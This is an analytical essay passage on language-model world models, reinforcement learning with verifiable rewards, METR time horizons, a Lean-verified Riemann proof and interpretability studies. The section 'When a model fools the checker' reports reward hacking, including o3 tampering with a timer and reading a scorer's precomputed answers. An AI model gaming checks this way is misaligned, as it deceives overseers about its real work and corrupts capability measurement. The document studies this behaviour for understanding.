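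Real agents don't do well at every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the main assumption fails. They trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless. But the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world, and it improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Recovering the model seemed to depend on good average performance.

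The theorem also assumes that agents don't choose at random, but language models usually pick their tokens at random from a probability distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below a half. The example of the door illustrates the reason for this limit. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between red and blue would do at least half as well as the best possible robot, but you could learn nothing from its choices.

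Cifuentes also extended the theorem to worlds that the agent can see only in part, which is the usual situation for a language model. Oddly, though, the extension defines goals by what really happens, even if the agent can't see it. If goals depend only on what the agent observes, the agent may do perfectly well without learning about the hidden part of the world. A coding agent that has to make a set of tests pass is in roughly this position, because it needs to learn only what makes the tests pass, which may be less than what makes the program work.

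The theorem rules out the sceptical position that a language model could reliably achieve long and varied goals in an environment while its behaviour contains no information about how that environment works. If "mere imitation" means competence without such information, then it cannot produce a general agent, at least under the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem does not show that any existing language model is a general agent of this kind. To show that, someone would have to measure how well the model achieves long goals in a particular environment, and success on a selection of benchmark tasks may not be enough. The theorem also has little relevance to a base model, which predicts text and has no goals of its own. Even for a capable agent, it shows only that an outsider can extract a world model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that the agent may not use one to plan.

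The theorem also supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model. Richens and colleagues cite his work when they argue that designers may do better to build in a world model explicitly, since agents have to learn one anyway. They add that training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, which is discouraging if that world is as complicated as ours. But LeCun can't infer that a system without an explicit world model has none, because a language model could acquire one in training.

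## The reply that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes progress fast

Karvonen's chess model had learned more about chess than it used when playing, because its training did not reward it for playing well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by contrast, a program checks each answer and the model is rewarded for correct ones. Many people who expect AGI within a few years base their case on this method. They argue that it can work wherever a program can check the result, and that models have improved very quickly since companies adopted it.

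### How the training works

Suppose a mathematics problem has a known answer. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Say two solutions are correct and six are wrong.

The training program now has to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each solution. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a popular way to do this, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each reward r_i with the rewards of the whole group:

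A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

A_i is the advantage of solution i. The mean of the eight rewards is 2/8, or 0.25. Their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct solution therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the correct solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, each in proportion to its solution's advantage.

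Rare results get larger advantages, whether positive or negative. If only one solution in eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65. If seven were correct, each would get only about +0.38, and the wrong one would get −2.65.

If all eight solutions are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight are wrong. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong solutions is

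1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

This is about 99 per cent when p is 0.5, but only 8 per cent when p is 0.01 and 0.8 per cent when p is 0.001. Engineers therefore look for problems that the model already solves some of the time, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds new ability.

GRPO also limits how far one group of solutions can change the model. If a token in a correct solution had a probability of 0.20 when the model wrote it, GRPO with a typical setting stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.24. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training on mathematics doesn't damage its other abilities.

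This is a crude way to learn. If a solution makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake as much as the correction. If the model passes a quarter of the time, each pass-or-fail result also provides only about 0.8 bits of information on average, even when the solution is 10,000 tokens long. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model a correct next token to learn from at every position. RLVR makes up for this with volume, since a program can check millions of solutions without anyone reading them.

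### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, named the method in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) and used it as the last stage of training for a set of open models. This stage used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check, such as a word limit. The gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, and from 42.0 to 43.7 per cent on a harder set.

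OpenAI had announced a much larger improvement two months earlier with o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent, while the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, so outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

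DeepSeek's report on its R1 models, published in January 2025, gave a much clearer answer. The researchers applied GRPO to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. During training, the accuracy of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the same AIME problems. It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one.

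DeepSeek-R1-Zero also began to write much longer solutions, in which it often rechecked earlier steps. Nobody had written examples of this for it to copy, although its pretraining text must have contained people correcting themselves. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, because the rewards didn't penalise either problem. DeepSeek therefore trained its main model, R1, on some readable examples before reinforcement learning.

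### Why some researchers expect more of the same

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, set out the optimistic argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025. They said that reinforcement learning had finally brought language models to expert performance in competitive programming and mathematics, where the feedback is good. They thought that models fall short elsewhere mostly because they lack good feedback and background information about the task, which companies can fix by building more training tasks. Douglas thought that current algorithms would be enough to automate most white-collar work if companies collected the right data, and that this would be worth the cost because employers spend so much on wages.

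Julian Schrittwieser, who helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero before joining Anthropic, relies more on measured trends. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), he compares people who dismiss AI because it still makes mistakes with people who dismissed Covid-19 in early 2020 because there were few cases. He argues that in both situations the rate of growth is more informative than the current level. He predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

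Their confidence alone is weak evidence, since all three work for Anthropic. Their argument also depends on how many valuable tasks have results that a program can check. Douglas and Bricken acknowledged this problem when they suggested that AI might do work worthy of a Nobel Prize before it wrote a novel worthy of a Pulitzer. That still looked plausible in late November 2026, when Mowshowitz reported a series of new mathematical proofs in his weekly review but wrote that AIs remained "remarkably bad" at writing. He also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had repeatedly tried to get models to write good prose and found it very hard. Dan Hendrycks, however, thought that Google's latest model, Gemini Neon, was great at writing.

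### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the measurements that Schrittwieser relied on. It asks skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

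Here h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is one half, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is four hours, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish it in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Schrittwieser's prediction of a full working day by mid-2026 was therefore correct if a model only has to succeed half the time, a standard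 few employers would accept.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic were closer to four months. In a year, the horizon would grow less than fourfold with a doubling time of 196 days, eightfold with one of four months and about 17-fold with one of 89 days.

The tests are now too short to show which rate is right. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Beyond that limit, the scores would look much the same whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. METR's tasks also resemble those used in RLVR, because a program can score most of them. The trend therefore shows fast progress where RLVR should work best, but is much weaker evidence of progress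 in jobs where nobody can say exactly what success is.

### When a model fools the checker

RLVR rewards whatever passes the check, which may not be what the engineers wanted. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. If two of its eight attempts pass because they alter the tests, each gets an advantage of +1.73, just as a correct solution would. Training then makes the model more likely to alter the tests, an example of what researchers call reward hacking.

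METR described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When it asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster, o3 changed the timer so that the program would always seem fast. In another task, o3 searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated. It cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked. It cheated in less than 1 per cent of its attempts at a larger set of more ordinary tasks, where it usually could not see the scoring.

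Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if testers count cheating as failure, 70 per cent if they count it as success, and 57 per cent (four out of seven) if they leave those attempts out. So the model's 50 per cent horizon could be shorter or longer than eight hours, depending on how testers count cheating.

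METR faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave three estimates of the model's time horizon and did not consider them robust. Counting every cheat as a failure gives a low estimate, which may understate what the model could do without cheating, because a run that ends in a shortcut often doesn't show whether the model could have done the work. The estimate is higher if cheats count as successes, but it then includes work that no customer would accept. Neither estimate measures how the model would have done if cheating had been impossible.

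Reward hacking is a serious problem for Douglas and Bricken's argument because it means companies need checkers that are hard to fool, as well as tasks with clear results. A better model is also likely to be better at finding flaws in the checker. Mathematics is the best case for RLVR because mathematicians can make the checks extremely strict.

### From exam answers to proofs

Mathematicians write the problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. The hardest problems, known as Tier 4, are meant to resemble research. Each has an answer that a program can check but that is almost impossible to guess, such as a very large number. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved,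 according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch then said that the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's corrections in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and those errors may have caused some of the early failures. But they cannot account for most of a rise from 5 to almost 98 per cent. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. A more important weakness is that the program checks only the final answer, and a model can sometimes find the right number without being able to prove it is right.

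A proof checker closes this gap. The best known is part of Lean, a programming language that Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s. A small part of Lean's code, called the kernel, uses basic logical axioms to look for gaps in a proof, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. This makes it an excellent source of rewards for training a model by RLVR.

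### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is 1/2. This implies that the number of primes up to a given point follows a smooth formula about as closely as it possibly could. For example, there are roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

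On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. Few people had expected one so soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecast on the site Metaculus had been 2035, and in July the 2040s, though he warns that many forecasters there do not keep their predictions up to date. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof was within 40 days, it answered 0.05 per cent.

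Claude had already tried and failed to resolve the hypothesis, though Anthropic reported in August that the attempt had led to a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. The final effort took about six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result announced by OpenAI and ends on 16 November, so a rival company's work was part of the background.

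Alpöge chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most 100 points. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that this technique does not work for whole numbers.

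Alpöge knew of a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas fitted together, and he guided Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. A chain of these lifts could serve the same purpose as a repeated zero. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, suggesting √X lifts for a calculation about the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that this one step would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude made tens of comparable advances.

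He also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Unusually for the author of a proof, he admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, may make no sense. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so readers might reasonably be cautious about how he divides the credit, but he also had a personal reason to claim more of it for himself.

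### How mathematicians checked it

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, endorsed a joint statement that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was the same as Mathlib's, which rules out his having proved an easier statement with the same name. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

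These checks guard against reward hacking unusually well. A model might produce code that looks like a proof but exploits a bug in Lean, so the communities ran the checkers on an exported copy that malicious code in the original files could not affect. Two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, separately confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His checks also covered Alpöge's generalised result, which extends the hypothesis to similar functions called Dirichlet L-functions, whereas the joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis.

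Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics, claimed on the day of the announcement that the proof might have a fatal flaw, and her posts spread widely among AI sceptics. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*, reports that, according to experts, the proof has held up. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medallist, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, according to Engadget's early report.

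The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing is weak evidence of whether the proof is correct, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, since it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

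### What nobody yet understands

Mathematicians know that the proof is correct, but no one yet fully understands why it works. Alpöge first said that he had released only code because a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which is still very hard to read.

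Much of the code was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines designed to be readable and a compact one of about 76,000. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for both, while people gave directions and suggestions, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Volunteers had removed only about 8 per cent of the original by deleting parts that the final theorem never used, and the result failed to compile. Sernau and Claude instead expanded all the definitions into one long argument, simplified it and repackaged it. In some places they used a different argument.

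Even so, when Sernau's team released the new versions, no mathematician had read the whole proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is trying to explain its ideas, with help from several AI models. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. By early December no journal had published a complete account that people could follow.

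The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede conclude from this that Claude has not produced a proof in the full sense. They argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng makes a similar point, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. She says that a helicopter flight to the top of Everest would be a great achievement in helicopter technology, but would have nothing to do with mountaineering.

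They may well be right about what mathematicians value. But the proof should still matter to someone who wants to know how capable AI is becoming. If Claude can find a valid argument that has eluded people for 167 years, it can do something that most sceptics did not expect from a language model. Understanding may also come later, since Rubinstein now has a correct proof to work from.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the whole process, and Marcus argues that a real AGI would not have needed him. Marcus complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long and teaches no general lessons about how to do mathematics. Alpöge withdrew the page count the next day, and the shorter versions of the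 proof make the complaint about length much weaker.

The objection about guidance is stronger. Alpöge chose the problem, recognised which earlier ideas were relevant and found the right setting for them, and nobody has shown that Claude could have done this by itself. But Marcus's test is demanding, because most human mathematicians could not have found the proof alone either. His argument counts against the claim that Claude can replace the best researchers. It is much weaker evidence that Claude only recombines familiar text, since Alpöge says Claude went beyond his own command of the mathematics.

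The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, draws the most ambitious conclusion. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that the methods should generalise to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better. This is Douglas and Bricken's argument with a much more impressive example. However, few tests are as fast, cheap and hard to cheat as checking a proof in Lean. An experiment in biology may take months, and a business plan may fail for reasons unrelated to its quality.

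### How much of the progress comes from this training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides the clearest evidence that RLVR itself improves performance, because DeepSeek measured the same model before and after training. But the model also wrote much longer answers by the end of training, so it used more computing power on each problem. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects using charts that OpenAI had published for o1. On his reading, letting the model think 100 times longer helped about as much as increasing its reinforcement learning 10,000-fold. If that holds for later models, much of the progress will depend on extra computing power that companies have to pay for every time somebody asks a question.

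METR's time horizons can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because each new model usually differs from the last in its pretraining, its reinforcement learning and the computing power behind both. The horizons have doubled faster since 2024, which fits the release of o1 that September, but companies were improving other things at the same time. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Better pretraining can also speed up RLVR, as Brockman said, because fewer groups of answers are entirely wrong.

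Harnesses complicate the picture further, since a better one can greatly raise the score of an unchanged model, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The Riemann proof drew on a strict checker, a large library of existing mathematics, a brilliant mathematician and a model with unknown amounts of each kind of training. Access to computing power probably helped too. ITHome quotes a programmer who said he was about 70 per cent of the way to his own shortened proof, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a 100-dollar subscription, when Anthropic's team finished theirs. Nobody has checked his unfinished version, but if he was right, Claude was not the only model that could help simplify the proof.

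To measure what RLVR contributes to long tasks, a company could train two copies of one base model in the same way, except that only one would receive RLVR, and then test both with the same harness and token limit. METR's trend doesn't include such a comparison, so it shows how quickly the companies' whole approach has been improving, but not how much of that improvement would continue if they could no longer find good checkers for new tasks.

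## Whether the internal representations amount to a world model

A probe can read the state of almost every square of an Othello board from the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves. Sceptics and defenders of language models both accept results like this but disagree about what explains them. The network might have one coherent structure, in which each situation has a single representation used for every purpose. Or it might have many local shortcuts that each work in a limited range of cases and together usually give the right answer.

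The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. Someone who knows a city's street plan can get round a closed road, while someone who has memorised directions for common journeys may be lost after one wrong turn. Both do equally well on familiar journeys, so researchers need tests that distinguish them. Even a coherent structure would be a world model only in the weak sense, since LeCun also requires a system to use it to simulate and plan.

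### Two tests of coherence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two tests for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The second checks whether the model correctly distinguishes the continuations that are possible after histories that lead to different states.

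Suppose a driver starts in the south-west corner of a town whose 16 intersections form a four-by-four grid of two-way streets. The directions "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same intersection, so any journey possible after one is possible after the other. If a model allows the driver to continue "east, east" after the first set of directions but not after the second, it fails the compression test, because it treats one intersection as two.

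The directions "east, east, north" lead to an intersection one block further east. Both intersections allow a turn in all four directions, so the next turn alone cannot show whether the model distinguishes them. But a driver can go east twice from the first intersection and only once from the second, which is next to the edge of town. A coherent model should therefore allow "east, east" only from the first. The test of distinction measures recall, the share of these distinguishing continuations that the model gets right, and precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

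Earlier tests often checked only whether a model's next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues show that such tests can mislead, using a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. They prove that a model has recovered the whole structure of the world if it identifies the legal next moves perfectly in every state, but a model that is only nearly perfect may have recovered almost none of it.

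### Driving through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed directions between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on the routes that were shortest after street lengths were altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes through the same streets. The first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of journeys not in its training data.

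They also tested how well the networks coped with detours, by replacing some of their chosen turns with other legal turns at random. Vafa and colleagues obtained these results:

| | Shortest routes | Routes with simulated traffic | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
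| Distinction (recall) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network almost always reached its destination when it chose every turn itself, but replacing one turn in a hundred made nearly a third of its routes fail. This is strong evidence that it had learned routes rather than the layout of the streets. The probe did not reveal this, since it could still identify the current intersection 91 per cent of the time.

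To picture what the networks had learned, the researchers generated 6,400 routes from each and drew a map on which those routes would be possible. They kept the real intersections and added an imaginary street only when a route needed one. The map for the random-route network contains streets that run in impossible directions and would have to pass above other streets. For comparison, the researchers drew a map from genuine routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes seem to be more than random errors.

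However, this strange map comes from the network that handled detours best. When the researchers replaced half its turns, the network still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time, so an incoherent map does not always make a network fragile.

The compression test is also very strict. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one history, and the network failed if even one turn in any of them had a probability below 1 per cent after the other history. If the continuations contained 1,500 turns in total, a network that made independent errors on one turn in 2,000 would pass only about 47 per cent of the time, which is close to the random-route network's score. The random-route network scored 100 per cent when the researchers compared only the next turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) objects that such tests depend on a sensitive threshold,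 and instead uses adversarial sequences, inputs chosen to expose a model's failures.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on championship games scored zero for compression, and 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves. The version trained on random games scored 98 per cent for compression, and 97 per cent of its games stayed legal under the same test. Training on prediction alone can therefore produce a coherent model of at least a small world.

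Good players and efficient taxi drivers visit only a small part of their worlds, which may explain why networks trained on their records learn so little about the rest. There were also more random games and routes, so the quantity of data might be the explanation instead. But the network trained with simulated traffic had about ten times as many training routes as the shortest-route network and did no better on compression, which suggests that variety matters more.

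### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Isaac Newton found a law of force that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns such a law. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on planets' paths in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

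The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe. Any learner given only a few examples has to guess the remaining cases, and its guesses show which cases it treats as alike. The probe examines these guesses, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

The method is easiest to follow with Othello. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled move sequences. Sequences that lead to the same board always have the same label. A network that generalises from boards should therefore predict the same label for two such sequences, even if it has seen neither label. After repeating this with 100 different sets of labels, the researchers calculate

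respecting the state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

and rescale both so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect. They need both measures because a network that gave every board the same label would be perfect on the first and useless on the second.

For the orbits, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invented 100 small tasks whose answers depended on this state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

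They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After receiving the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger experiment with thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that started from the true masses and positions produced predictions from which the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

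Missing information about mass can't fully explain the failure. A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so a network trained on paths could hardly learn that mass. But in the larger experiment the researchers gave the network two force values from each test system, which left it only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the study with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the program found a force proportional to m₁/e^r. By that formula, doubling the distance from 10 to 20 units would weaken the force about 22,000-fold, when it should weaken it fourfold.

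The network may still have had a world model. The researchers generated the main set of orbits from Kepler's equation and left out the pull between planets, so a network could predict them from the geometry of ellipses without representing force. That model would be narrower than Newton's but correct. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a world model that the researcher has specified in advance.

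Their Othello results suggest that a network instead keeps enough of the board for the task its training rewarded. Networks tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one to reproduce the whole board, it often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right legal moves.

Even so, learning to predict moves helped the network with a different task. When the researchers trained it to judge which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for an identical network that had not been trained on moves. The first network's representation of the board was therefore useful for a new purpose, which is hard to explain if it contained only tricks for finding legal moves.

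### Networks that work by many narrow rules

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT in 2024 found many separate rules tied to particular squares, whereas a person following a game updates the board after each move using one rule for flipping discs that applies everywhere. One component responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs are already on B4 and C4, the next two squares in the line. It pushes the network towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. It does not respond to similar patterns elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, but later layers then correct the mistake. The researchers also found about 600 components that each detect patterns making one particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network also contained a more compact procedure, but thought a collection of independent rules more likely.

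Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found much the same in four general-purpose language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They gave the models short calculations such as "226 − 68 =", replaced individual activations with ones from a different calculation, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 components (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

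Most of these components followed simple patterns. One, for example, became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made those numbers more probable as answers. Suppose a second component makes numbers that end in 8 more probable, and a third does the same for numbers below 165. The correct answer, 158, is then the only number that all three make more probable, although none of them performs the subtraction.

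When the researchers switched off all the components that followed one kind of rule, accuracy on the calculations where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. In one model that they examined at several stages of training, the rules appeared early and gradually increased in number, and no general method of calculation replaced them.

This is good evidence that a language model can give mostly correct answers without an algorithm, as Marcus would expect. But the models had an unusual handicap, because they treat a number such as 226 as a single token and the school method of subtraction works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The models also had to answer at once, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought can set out the calculation column by column, even if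 it uses narrow rules for each step.

### When a collection of rules is a model

Defenders of language models can reply that narrow rules are the form a world model takes in this kind of network. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it cannot update the board one move at a time and has to check many squares at once. Similarly, a few lines of ordinary code can find every legal move by applying one rule to each square in turn, but someone who could observe only the processor would see a long series of local checks.

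Othello-GPT supports this reply, because its rules add up to coherent behaviour. The version trained on random games passed both of Vafa and colleagues' tests, and editing its representation of the board changes its predictions in the right way, even for boards that no legal game could reach. It is hard to say what more a model of the board would have to do. The arithmetic rules are less impressive by the same standard, since they give wrong answers to some ordinary calculations. The better test of a world model is therefore whether the rules stay consistent in situations that the training data did not cover, since finding many rules inside a network doesn't settle whether it has one.

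People also get by with partial models. A commuter may know two ways to work without knowing where they cross, and astronomers used Kepler's laws for decades before anyone could explain them. These examples are a fair reply to the claim that general intelligence requires a complete and consistent picture of the world. They don't justify the shortest-route taxi network's failures after detours, though, because a human driver who could find the quickest way across Manhattan would rarely be lost after one unexpected turn.

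### Tests on large general models

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks each learned one narrow task. A network trained only on taxi directions gains little from representing streets in a way that would help with anything else. A large language model has to predict text about journeys, road closures and maps, so it might benefit more from a single representation of a city. This defence does not cover the arithmetic study or some of the other tests, because they examined general models.

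In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave each model two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether each of five further statements could be true. A model passed only if its answers under the two sets of clues matched for all five statements. GPT-4 passed 21 per cent of the time, and the best model passed 53 per cent of the time.

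These scores sound worse than they are. If a model judged each statement correctly 84 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, its two answers would agree about 73 per cent of the time. All five pairs would then agree only 21 per cent of the time, which is GPT-4's score. The result may therefore show only that GPT-4 reasoned unreliably, not that it represented the two sets of clues as different situations.

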